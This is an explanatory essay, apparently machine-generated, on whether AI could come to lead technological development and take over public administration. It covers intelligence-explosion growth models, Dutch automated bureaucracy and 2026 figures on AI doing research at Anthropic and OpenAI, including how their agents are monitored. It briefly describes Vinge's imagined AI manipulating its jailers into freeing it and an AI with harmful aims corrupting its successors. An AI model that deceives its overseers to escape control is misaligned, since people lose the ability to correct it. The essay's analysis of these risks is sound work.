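# AI leadership of technological development and the loss of human control over public administration

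## The argument and its four claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology grows too fast for humans to direct or predict. Most writers on it have pictured laboratories where machines design better machines. A broader argument, which draws on the literature about the singularity and about takeover by artificial intelligence (AI), extends the idea to government. In this scenario, people would permanently lose control of both technological development and the state's everyday decisions. The argument consists of four claims.

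1. AI comes to lead technological development.
2. Development then outruns human direction.
3. Public administration, meaning the agencies and officials that carry out law and policy, hands its decisions to AI.
4. Nobody can in practice undo the handover.

The four claims are separable, although their numbering suggests a chain. A state could hand its administration to software without an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems). The Netherlands had partly done this by 2002. Administration could also stay under human control after an intelligence explosion, if legislatures reserved decisions about benefits and permits for officials and accepted slower service. Each claim therefore needs its own premise. Work on machine intelligence supplies most of the premises for claims 1 and 2, and a largely separate line of work on bureaucracy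 bears on claims 3 and 4.

### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's reasoning, if sound, shows that machines would build machines, but it does not show whether people would go on directing them.

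Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described what would follow as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it could be confined. A prisoner that thought a million times faster than its jailers, he argued, would within some years of its own time come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free it. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for the aftermath. He also argued that nobody would stop the process. Even if every government feared the outcome, he held, the economic and military advantage of each advance is so great that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Unlike the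 analogies, this is a claim about firms and governments, and their conduct can be evidence for or against it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into three premises that can be disputed separately. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other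 intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disinclination, active prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war.

The step from AI+ to AI++ works by induction. If the first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some margin, and every such system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, a long enough series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis may fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Gains that keep halving in this way level off at a total of about 21%. The growth equations in the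 next section also depend on whether returns diminish.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and for the capacities people care about to rise with it. Whether a given capacity would do so is a substantive question, and Chalmers found it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Skill at judging hard cases in a benefits office might lag behind skill at writing code, in which case an explosion in coding ability would give governments no particular reason to hand those cases over to AI.

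A machine that designed its successor to a human specification would fit Chalmers's premises but fall short of claim 1. Technological leadership means choosing which problems to work on, how to work on them and what counts as success, whereas execution means carrying out assigned work. When staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ask Claude to make the training code of a small language model run faster, Claude is executing, and the people who chose the problem and the measure of success are leading. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026, according to *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* (2026), published by the Russian outlet The Insider. The company said its models did well once a person had set the goal but worse on more abstract requests, and it regarded this as the main barrier to a system that could create its own successor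 unaided. Claim 1 therefore requires not only technical skill but also that AI choose research problems well and that people let it choose them.

Claim 2 concerns human control, the ability of people with legal authority to understand, change and stop what a system does. A minister has control over a fraud-detection program if her staff can find out why it flagged a family, change the criteria and switch it off. Fast progress does not by itself remove this control, since a regulator can close a factory without understanding every machine in it. The claim also requires that people can no longer judge what the systems are doing, or that they can judge it but would lose too much by stopping them. Vinge relied on the second possibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has emphasized the first. He has said that if AI systems start to shape the research agenda for their own training, people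 may lack the instincts to assess the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

### Discretion leaves the front office

Administrative discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to judge an individual case. The head of the Dutch student grants department once used it when he saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The story comes from Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration. Their article *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) traced what happened to this kind of discretion when computers arrived, and gave the change its name.

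Bovens and Zouridis started from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has considerable discretion in granting benefits or imposing penalties. In the old grants department, officials guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The ministry mechanised the work from the mid-1960s. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the award the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in forms, and a person looked at a case if the student lodged an objection. After another reorganisation, around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency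 drew on the records of the tax authority and the municipalities. They called the stage with officials behind computers a "screen-level" bureaucracy, and the stage in which no official handles routine cases a "system-level" one.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a speeding driver might face a police officer, then a public prosecutor, then a judge, each of whom could weigh the circumstances. Parliament then moved the offences from criminal to administrative law, after which cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computers turned the data into fines. Prosecutors had been able to reduce the fine for a driver who proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this.

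This required large numbers of similar cases, a centralised agency and laws with an if/then structure that programmers could translate into code. It did not require machine learning, let alone an intelligence explosion. Bovens and Zouridis confined their thesis to such "decision-making factories" and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They also saw real gains. An official may be influenced by seeing that an applicant came by car, but software is not. They cited research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that research arose where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

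Discretion passed from street-level officials to the system designers, legal staff and IT specialists who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. An administrative court once rejected the reading of the rules on students' travel expenses that they had built into the software. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject eighteen years later and still found "system-level" the better description of agencies that had once employed masses of street-level officials. The Dutch cases only partly support claim 3, because although the officials who met the public no longer made the decisions, other people had written the rules that produced them, and a court could overrule those people.

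In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher gave a reason to think that the designers, too, could lose control of decisions. He defined "algocracy" as a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so constrain what the people in the system can do. He applied a scale from the debate on military drones to tax enforcement. With a human *in* the loop, the software selects people for audit only when an official asks. With a human *on* the loop, it sifts the data constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans *out of* the loop, the software does everything.

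Danaher's argument has two premises. The first is that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it. The second is that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concluded that this reliance threatens legitimacy. One objection is that governments could insist on comprehensible software. Danaher agreed that this was possible in principle but named three obstacles. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect much of the code. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, so their programmers often cannot explain a given output. Finally, each new program is built on older ones written by other teams. Another objection is that power really lies with the programmers. Danaher replied that the systems may outgrow even them, and that rule by a coding elite would hardly be more legitimate.

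That last reply serves Danaher's purpose better than it supports claim 3, because if programmers remain in charge, the state has replaced one set of human decision-makers with another. That may be illegitimate, but it doesn't hand control to AI. Claim 3 needs the stronger premise that the outcome depends on rules no person chose or could readily explain, and that governments adopt such systems anyway. Danaher gave reasons why they might. An understaffed revenue agency can catch evasion that its officials would miss, and a well-built system may discriminate less than an official does, although he noted that bias can also enter the code.

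### Going back

A state is practically irreversible if people could undo it in principle, but only with losses or delays that nobody able to undo it would or could bear. A tax authority that dismissed its assessors twenty years ago could hire and train new ones, but the government might have to go without much of its revenue while they learned the work. Danaher's main illustration is similar. In some Amazon warehouses, an algorithm assigns goods to any free shelf space, books beside kitchenware, and the workers cannot find anything without its directions. Amazon could presumably sort the shelves again, but the interruption would cost more as more orders came to depend on the algorithm.

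Claim 4 needs evidence that costs of this kind make attempts at reversal fail, and the early Dutch record is ambiguous. By the mid-1990s, large numbers of students were complaining about the automated grants agency, and its own staff disliked their conveyor-belt work. Management responded with a new computer system that reduced human handling still further. This shows that management preferred further automation, but not that it was unable to reverse course. Bovens and Zouridis assumed that repair was possible, and proposed parliamentary review of the software, hardship clauses for cases the rules do not fit, and public access to the decision trees. A later section considers how far a handover might lead to lock-in, where institutions or values stay fixed for a very long time.

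This state could come about in two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, usually suddenly; Vinge imagined the old rules gone "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Danaher explicitly excluded the seizure of government by computers as a different subject. In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues have analysed for the state, people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power. The Dutch history resembles the gradual route. Politicians approved each change in the rules and each investment in technology, yet Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody had openly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable. A sudden takeover depends heavily on claims 1 and 2, while the gradual route can lead to the outcomes in claims 3 and 4 with much less capable machines.

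### "Singularity" in 2026

Chalmers distinguished three senses of the word "singularity". The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, the strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity, and what he called the core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. Leaders of AI laboratories now use the word to describe the present, and seldom say which sense they mean. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026. Axios' August report *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which carried the remark, added that humans still select the research goals and validate the results. Claim 1 had therefore not yet come true under the definition of leadership above.

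Clark made his strongest claim at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, where he told economists and officials, "The singularity is here" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). When he published the speech two days later in *Import AI 477* (2026), he wrote more cautiously of the singularity's "early stages". He meant a feedback loop in which AI speeds up science and the discoveries make better AI possible. He also has a stake in being believed, since Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in November (TVN24, *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*). According to the same report, Clark considered AI to be still under human control but thought only a few years remained to put safeguards in place. As he uses the term, then, the singularity can begin while claim 2 is still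 false.

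## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

The strict sense of "singularity", in which intelligence goes to infinity, comes from a class of growth equations. These equations give the strictest form of claim 1, in which AI's capability exceeds every finite level before a fixed date once AI does the research. Most models of this kind start from one equation.

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The speed depends on A because the equation describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The exponent r sets how strongly the speed depends on A. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the yearly percentage falls. When r is above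 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage rises and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite value before a fixed date.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1 a year. Solving the equation for four values of r gives these results.

| r | A after 1 year | A after 4 years | A after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 148 |
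| 1.2 | 3.1 | 3,125 | asymptote at 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | none (asymptote at 2 years) | none |

After a year, the curve for r = 1.2 is only about 12% above the exponential, a gap that would be undetectable with a measurement error of that size. By the fourth year, the curve is 57 times higher than the exponential.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubted that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Modellers typically expect the equation to stop fitting before the asymptote, when some limit it leaves out starts to constrain growth. A curve with r above 1 could still describe a long stretch of progress better than an exponential does, and it is worth testing how long that stretch would be.

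### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models take r from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain how ideas accumulate when each new one is harder to find than the last. His central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A stands for technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for the productivity of each. The parameter λ is at most 1. It reflects the fact that twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The parameter β is positive and measures "fishing out": researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further percentage gain costs more work.

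With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which increased the number of people looking for ideas.

AI could replace that slow demographic step. If an AI system can do research as well as a person, the size of the research workforce depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Let C be the computing power devoted to research and let A now be the efficiency with which AI uses it. Then L = CA, and doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

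dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra research from a larger AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. The first takes just under eight months, and infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years, the asymptote in the table. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5 and each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. The number of AI researchers still grows in that case, but the problems get harder at a faster rate.

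### The time each generation takes

Ord's main correction is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. The two always go together in the equation with A^r, but he showed that this is a peculiarity of that formula. If dA/dt equals A log(A), for example, A grows as a double exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Growth could follow this law if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord acknowledged that, among continuous equations of this kind, the range between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and that a modest fishing-out effect could push growth out of it.

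The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes. The equations above treat progress as continuous, with every efficiency gain feeding back into research at once. Real feedback comes in steps, because engineers or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a better model before it can help build the next. Ord called the length of one such cycle the "generation time". Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A can go to infinity by a given date only if infinitely many generations occur before then.

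If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into one year. A would then have an asymptote at the end of that year even if every generation added the same fixed amount. But the eleventh generation would have to take about four hours, and the twentieth about thirty seconds.

If each generation takes a fixed three months, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, four in a year, so A cannot reach an asymptote, however large the gains. The gains can still be enormous. If each generation adds the square of the current value, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within the first year and passes three million three months later. The continuous version of the same rule reaches its asymptote after three months.

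Making each generation shorter than the last is not enough either to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, unless they shrink quickly. If the first generation takes six months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so only finitely many generations can finish before any given date.

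Ord considered it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expected the gains to run out soon if nothing else changed. Improving the training of the underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He therefore found it plausible that progress would start as a human-speed exponential, accelerate while automation shortens the generations, settle into a much faster exponential when they can shrink no further, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar limit in a different model, in which the length of the development cycle restricts how far feedback can amplify progress when research throughput is high.

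Accelerating growth in capability is not enough to show that it is heading towards an asymptote. Suppose that some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the equation with A^r, rising percentages imply an asymptote, but Ord pointed out that this pattern would not lead to one if it continued. The doubling time of capability can also fall towards zero while every generation takes three months, provided that each generation brings a bigger gain than the last. Ord proposed that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

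### Feedback through the wider economy

The derivation above has only one kind of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Tom Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), extends it to a network of sectors. The paper keeps Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find and adds two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns, even if no single sector meets that condition alone.

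They also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and research in the other sectors automated by only 5%, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks, as long as further tasks were automated fast enough.

The six-year result assumes that software research no longer needs people. The simulation does not estimate when, or whether, laboratories will achieve this full automation. Ord's correction also applies, because he discussed the model as an example of the continuous approach, in which gains feed back without delay. With a lower limit on generation time, the same parameters could produce a steep rise but no singularity.

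Trammell and Korinek expect less from automated research alone. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), they reviewed models in which machines do essentially all work. They found that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it by itself. Korinek also co-wrote the NBER simulation, and the two findings are compatible because the simulation includes feedback from the rest of the economy.

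### Do ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) made the most detailed case against these growth assumptions. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he denied that anyone has given good reason to expect very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He considered the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

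Thorstad used world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted this kind of growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity by 2026. The United Nations projections he cited have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord's point that a model may be accurate for a limited period does not remove the difficulty, because the population data did not show when the hyperbola would stop fitting.

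Thorstad found the same weakness in Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which ties skill at designing AI to intelligence. Chalmers had supported the thesis by suggesting that a small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also objected that Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

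Thorstad also criticised the quantitative argument of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the idea of an explosion. Bostrom modelled the rate of AI progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. In one of his models, effort rises and difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which puts r at about 2. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by asking readers to imagine capacity doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad answered that the effort had been far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace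 by using far more labour and capital.

He also cited drug research, where a billion dollars in constant prices yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, research budgets in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell. He argued that using AI as the researcher would not help much, because fishing-out is a feature of the problems and any sensible researcher solves the easy ones first.

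The growth models already account for declining productivity through β, and it rules out an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ. The ratio λ/β can be estimated using Jones's equation. When technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. A field whose efficiency doubles every year while its workforce doubles every two years has a ratio of 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of human researchers to measure effort. They found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. In their model, feedback would therefore overcome diminishing returns, and the first systems able to fully automate AI development might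 produce dramatically better ones within months on a fixed stock of chips.

For Thorstad's own example, the same arithmetic puts λ/β at roughly 5, well above the threshold. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If AI had supplied the chip researchers, and better chips had increased their number in proportion, the loop would have been explosive despite the falling productivity. The calculation treats capital as if it were labour and, like the estimate for software, covers only the past.

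Thorstad's better objection is that such ratios describe only the period in which they were measured. The smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so a ratio measured while there was room to shrink them is weak evidence of what follows. Ord came to a similar view from the mathematics. Whether a process has an asymptote depends on its whole course, and strong growth over one stretch can offset weak growth over another. Returns measured over a finite period are evidence, but they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

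Thorstad still doubts whether more computing power produces proportionately more intelligence. He cited work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, this finding depends on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, which, as Ord noted, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. A program that gains a fixed number of Elo points each year also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so its progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The choice of scale does not affect whether an asymptote exists, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. It does affect whether growth looks faster than exponential. Neither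 scale measures how much more a stronger player could contribute to AI research.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. Thorstad illustrated the general point with an algorithm: if nine-tenths of its work becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot go any faster, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. If experiments are the part that cannot be sped up, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips to become available.

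*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models when a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. The model's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily researchers and computing power for research can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory increases its computing power per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or running them on a smaller scale. The condition for an explosion is then still that λ exceeds β. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is harder to meet, because λ is first multiplied by the weight of labour in research. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and a weight of 60%, the product is 0.42, which is less than β, so the explosion fails.

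If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and even unlimited AI labour yields a limited amount of research on a fixed stock of chips. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu found this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

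Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. These data alone give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that AI labour could largely replace experiments. But the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a laboratory could afford, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

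One specification thus leaves an explosion possible and the other practically excludes it, and the data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Their staff figures did not separate researchers from other employees. For research computing, they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes in advance the number of large experiments each laboratory could run. The first estimate rests on better data, but if its specification were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the result.

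Experiments are only one possible constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists others, including human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, computing power to run AI researchers or train new models, and high-quality data. Economists disagree about the data constraint, because some attribute most progress in algorithms to methods that get more out of the same data.

### Efficiency, intelligence and control

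Much of the recent modelling describes gains in efficiency. In the derivation of r = 1 + λ − β, a rise in A lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher that is no better than before. Ord called the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and noted that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He thought the efficiency models could be a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

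*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a combination of tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In the model, technology has two separate effects: better efficiency yields more AI research from each chip, while better capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so running more copies of an AI cannot compensate for a task that none of them can perform. If AI could write and run every experiment but could not recognise which results mattered, the speed of human judgement would limit the pace of research.

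Ord raised a related doubt about current training methods. Much recent progress relies on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical proofs and working code. Where no such check exists, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. If so, AI's judgement of hard benefits cases could lag behind its coding, partly because no program can verify that an official weighed a family's hardship correctly.

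The models also do not show that AI would lead technological development. They assume that AI can replace human researchers, and they combine all research labour in a single quantity, L, which does not distinguish a system that chooses the research problem from one that carries out an assigned experiment. A laboratory could have an AI workforce with λ greater than β while people still decide what that workforce works on.

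Human control enters the equations only through C, the computing power used for research, which most of the models hold constant. In the example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, halving C at the start moves the asymptote from five years to just over eight. Setting C to zero stops the growth. People own the chips and could in principle do either, but λ and β don't measure whether they would notice in time or accept the losses. Monitoring laboratories one by one might not be enough. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that laboratories share can make progress across the whole field self-amplifying even when progress at each individual laboratory is not.

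Claim 2 can hold without an asymptote. Ord warned that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. Safety research and public deliberation might not speed up with it. A single AI system with harmful aims could also corrupt every successor it helped to build. If a parliament took two years to pass a law on AI, the law would lag behind the technology by what had previously been twenty years of progress.

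## How much of AI research AI now does

The growth models assume that AI can replace human researchers. In September 2026 two laboratories published figures on how far it has done so. Anthropic rated how much of its own research and development (R&D) Claude carries out, and OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". At both companies AI was doing far more of the work than at the start of the year. Claim 1 also requires AI to choose the problems, the methods and the measure of success, but the figures are much weaker evidence of that.

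### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At AL0 people work without AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as the level where AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A system at AL5 would, without human involvement, identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

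To list what its researchers and engineers do, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its Slack messages, work records and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The website Globaia reports that the 378 most detailed headings range from designing experiments to fixing a broken training run. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

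By these ratings, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, 3% in April, 14% in June and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, whereas a year earlier AI had only assisted with most of it. None of the work had reached AL5. The rise may be steep partly because of how the index counts tasks, and it does not imply that Claude became 26 times as useful. If Claude could already do much of a task in February but needed close direction, a modest improvement would move that task from AL3 to AL4, and many tasks could make that move within a few months of each other.

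Because Claude rated its own contribution, Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. Globaia reports that Claude and staff chose the same level 59% of the time and came within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time. Claude's higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean it has better judgement. If three people rate a task 3, 3 and 4, a rater who chooses 3 agrees with two of the three people, but only one of the three pairs of people agrees. The low agreement among staff suggests that neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, and an error of one level can move a task into or out of the 26%.

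AL4 is also some way from technological leadership. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Claude reads the logs, finds a fault and tests a repair, and the engineer approves it. Claude has led the task in Anthropic's sense and chosen how to do the work, but the engineer decided that the crash was worth investigating and that the repair was good enough.

Epoch AI's map of the work at leading laboratories separates these roles more clearly by rating 62 tasks on the same scale. Epoch estimates that AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it, generating training data and launching training runs. It rates choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. Epoch calls the ratings best guesses meant to start a discussion. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's index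 could rise well above 26% without any change in who directs the research, because much of the work is building and running things.

The supervision that AL4 presupposes is harder to assess. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, which use software tools to carry out sequences of actions, were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automatic monitoring checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to a human reviewer. Staff also see the results of the tasks they assign, so these 50 are only part of the human oversight. But a task can qualify as AL4 whether the supervisor tests the result or just accepts it. If automation bias is common among supervisors,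 people lead less of the work than the scale implies.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of creating an automated research intern, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had done so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as software that completes clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. Under this definition, people choose the assignments and may help along the way.

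Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention might be a one-line answer or a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't show how much of the thinking people supplied. OpenAI also reported that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, which matters for an AI intern whose assignments can last several days.

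In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also includes agent time that produces nothing usable.

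Other indicators are closer to research output but no easier to interpret. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more of people's time as other tasks get faster.

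OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into phases of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence of human leadership than it looks, because the company measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, and abandoning a research programme takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for one experiment. OpenAI's description of who decides is more direct evidence. It says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Those decisions count as technological leadership under the definition in claim 1.

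OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It intends this system, too, to work under human supervision, so even if it met the target, claim 1 would be true only if people also stopped choosing the research agenda, or could no longer judge the proposals and so chose it in name only.

### Testing agents on unpublished research

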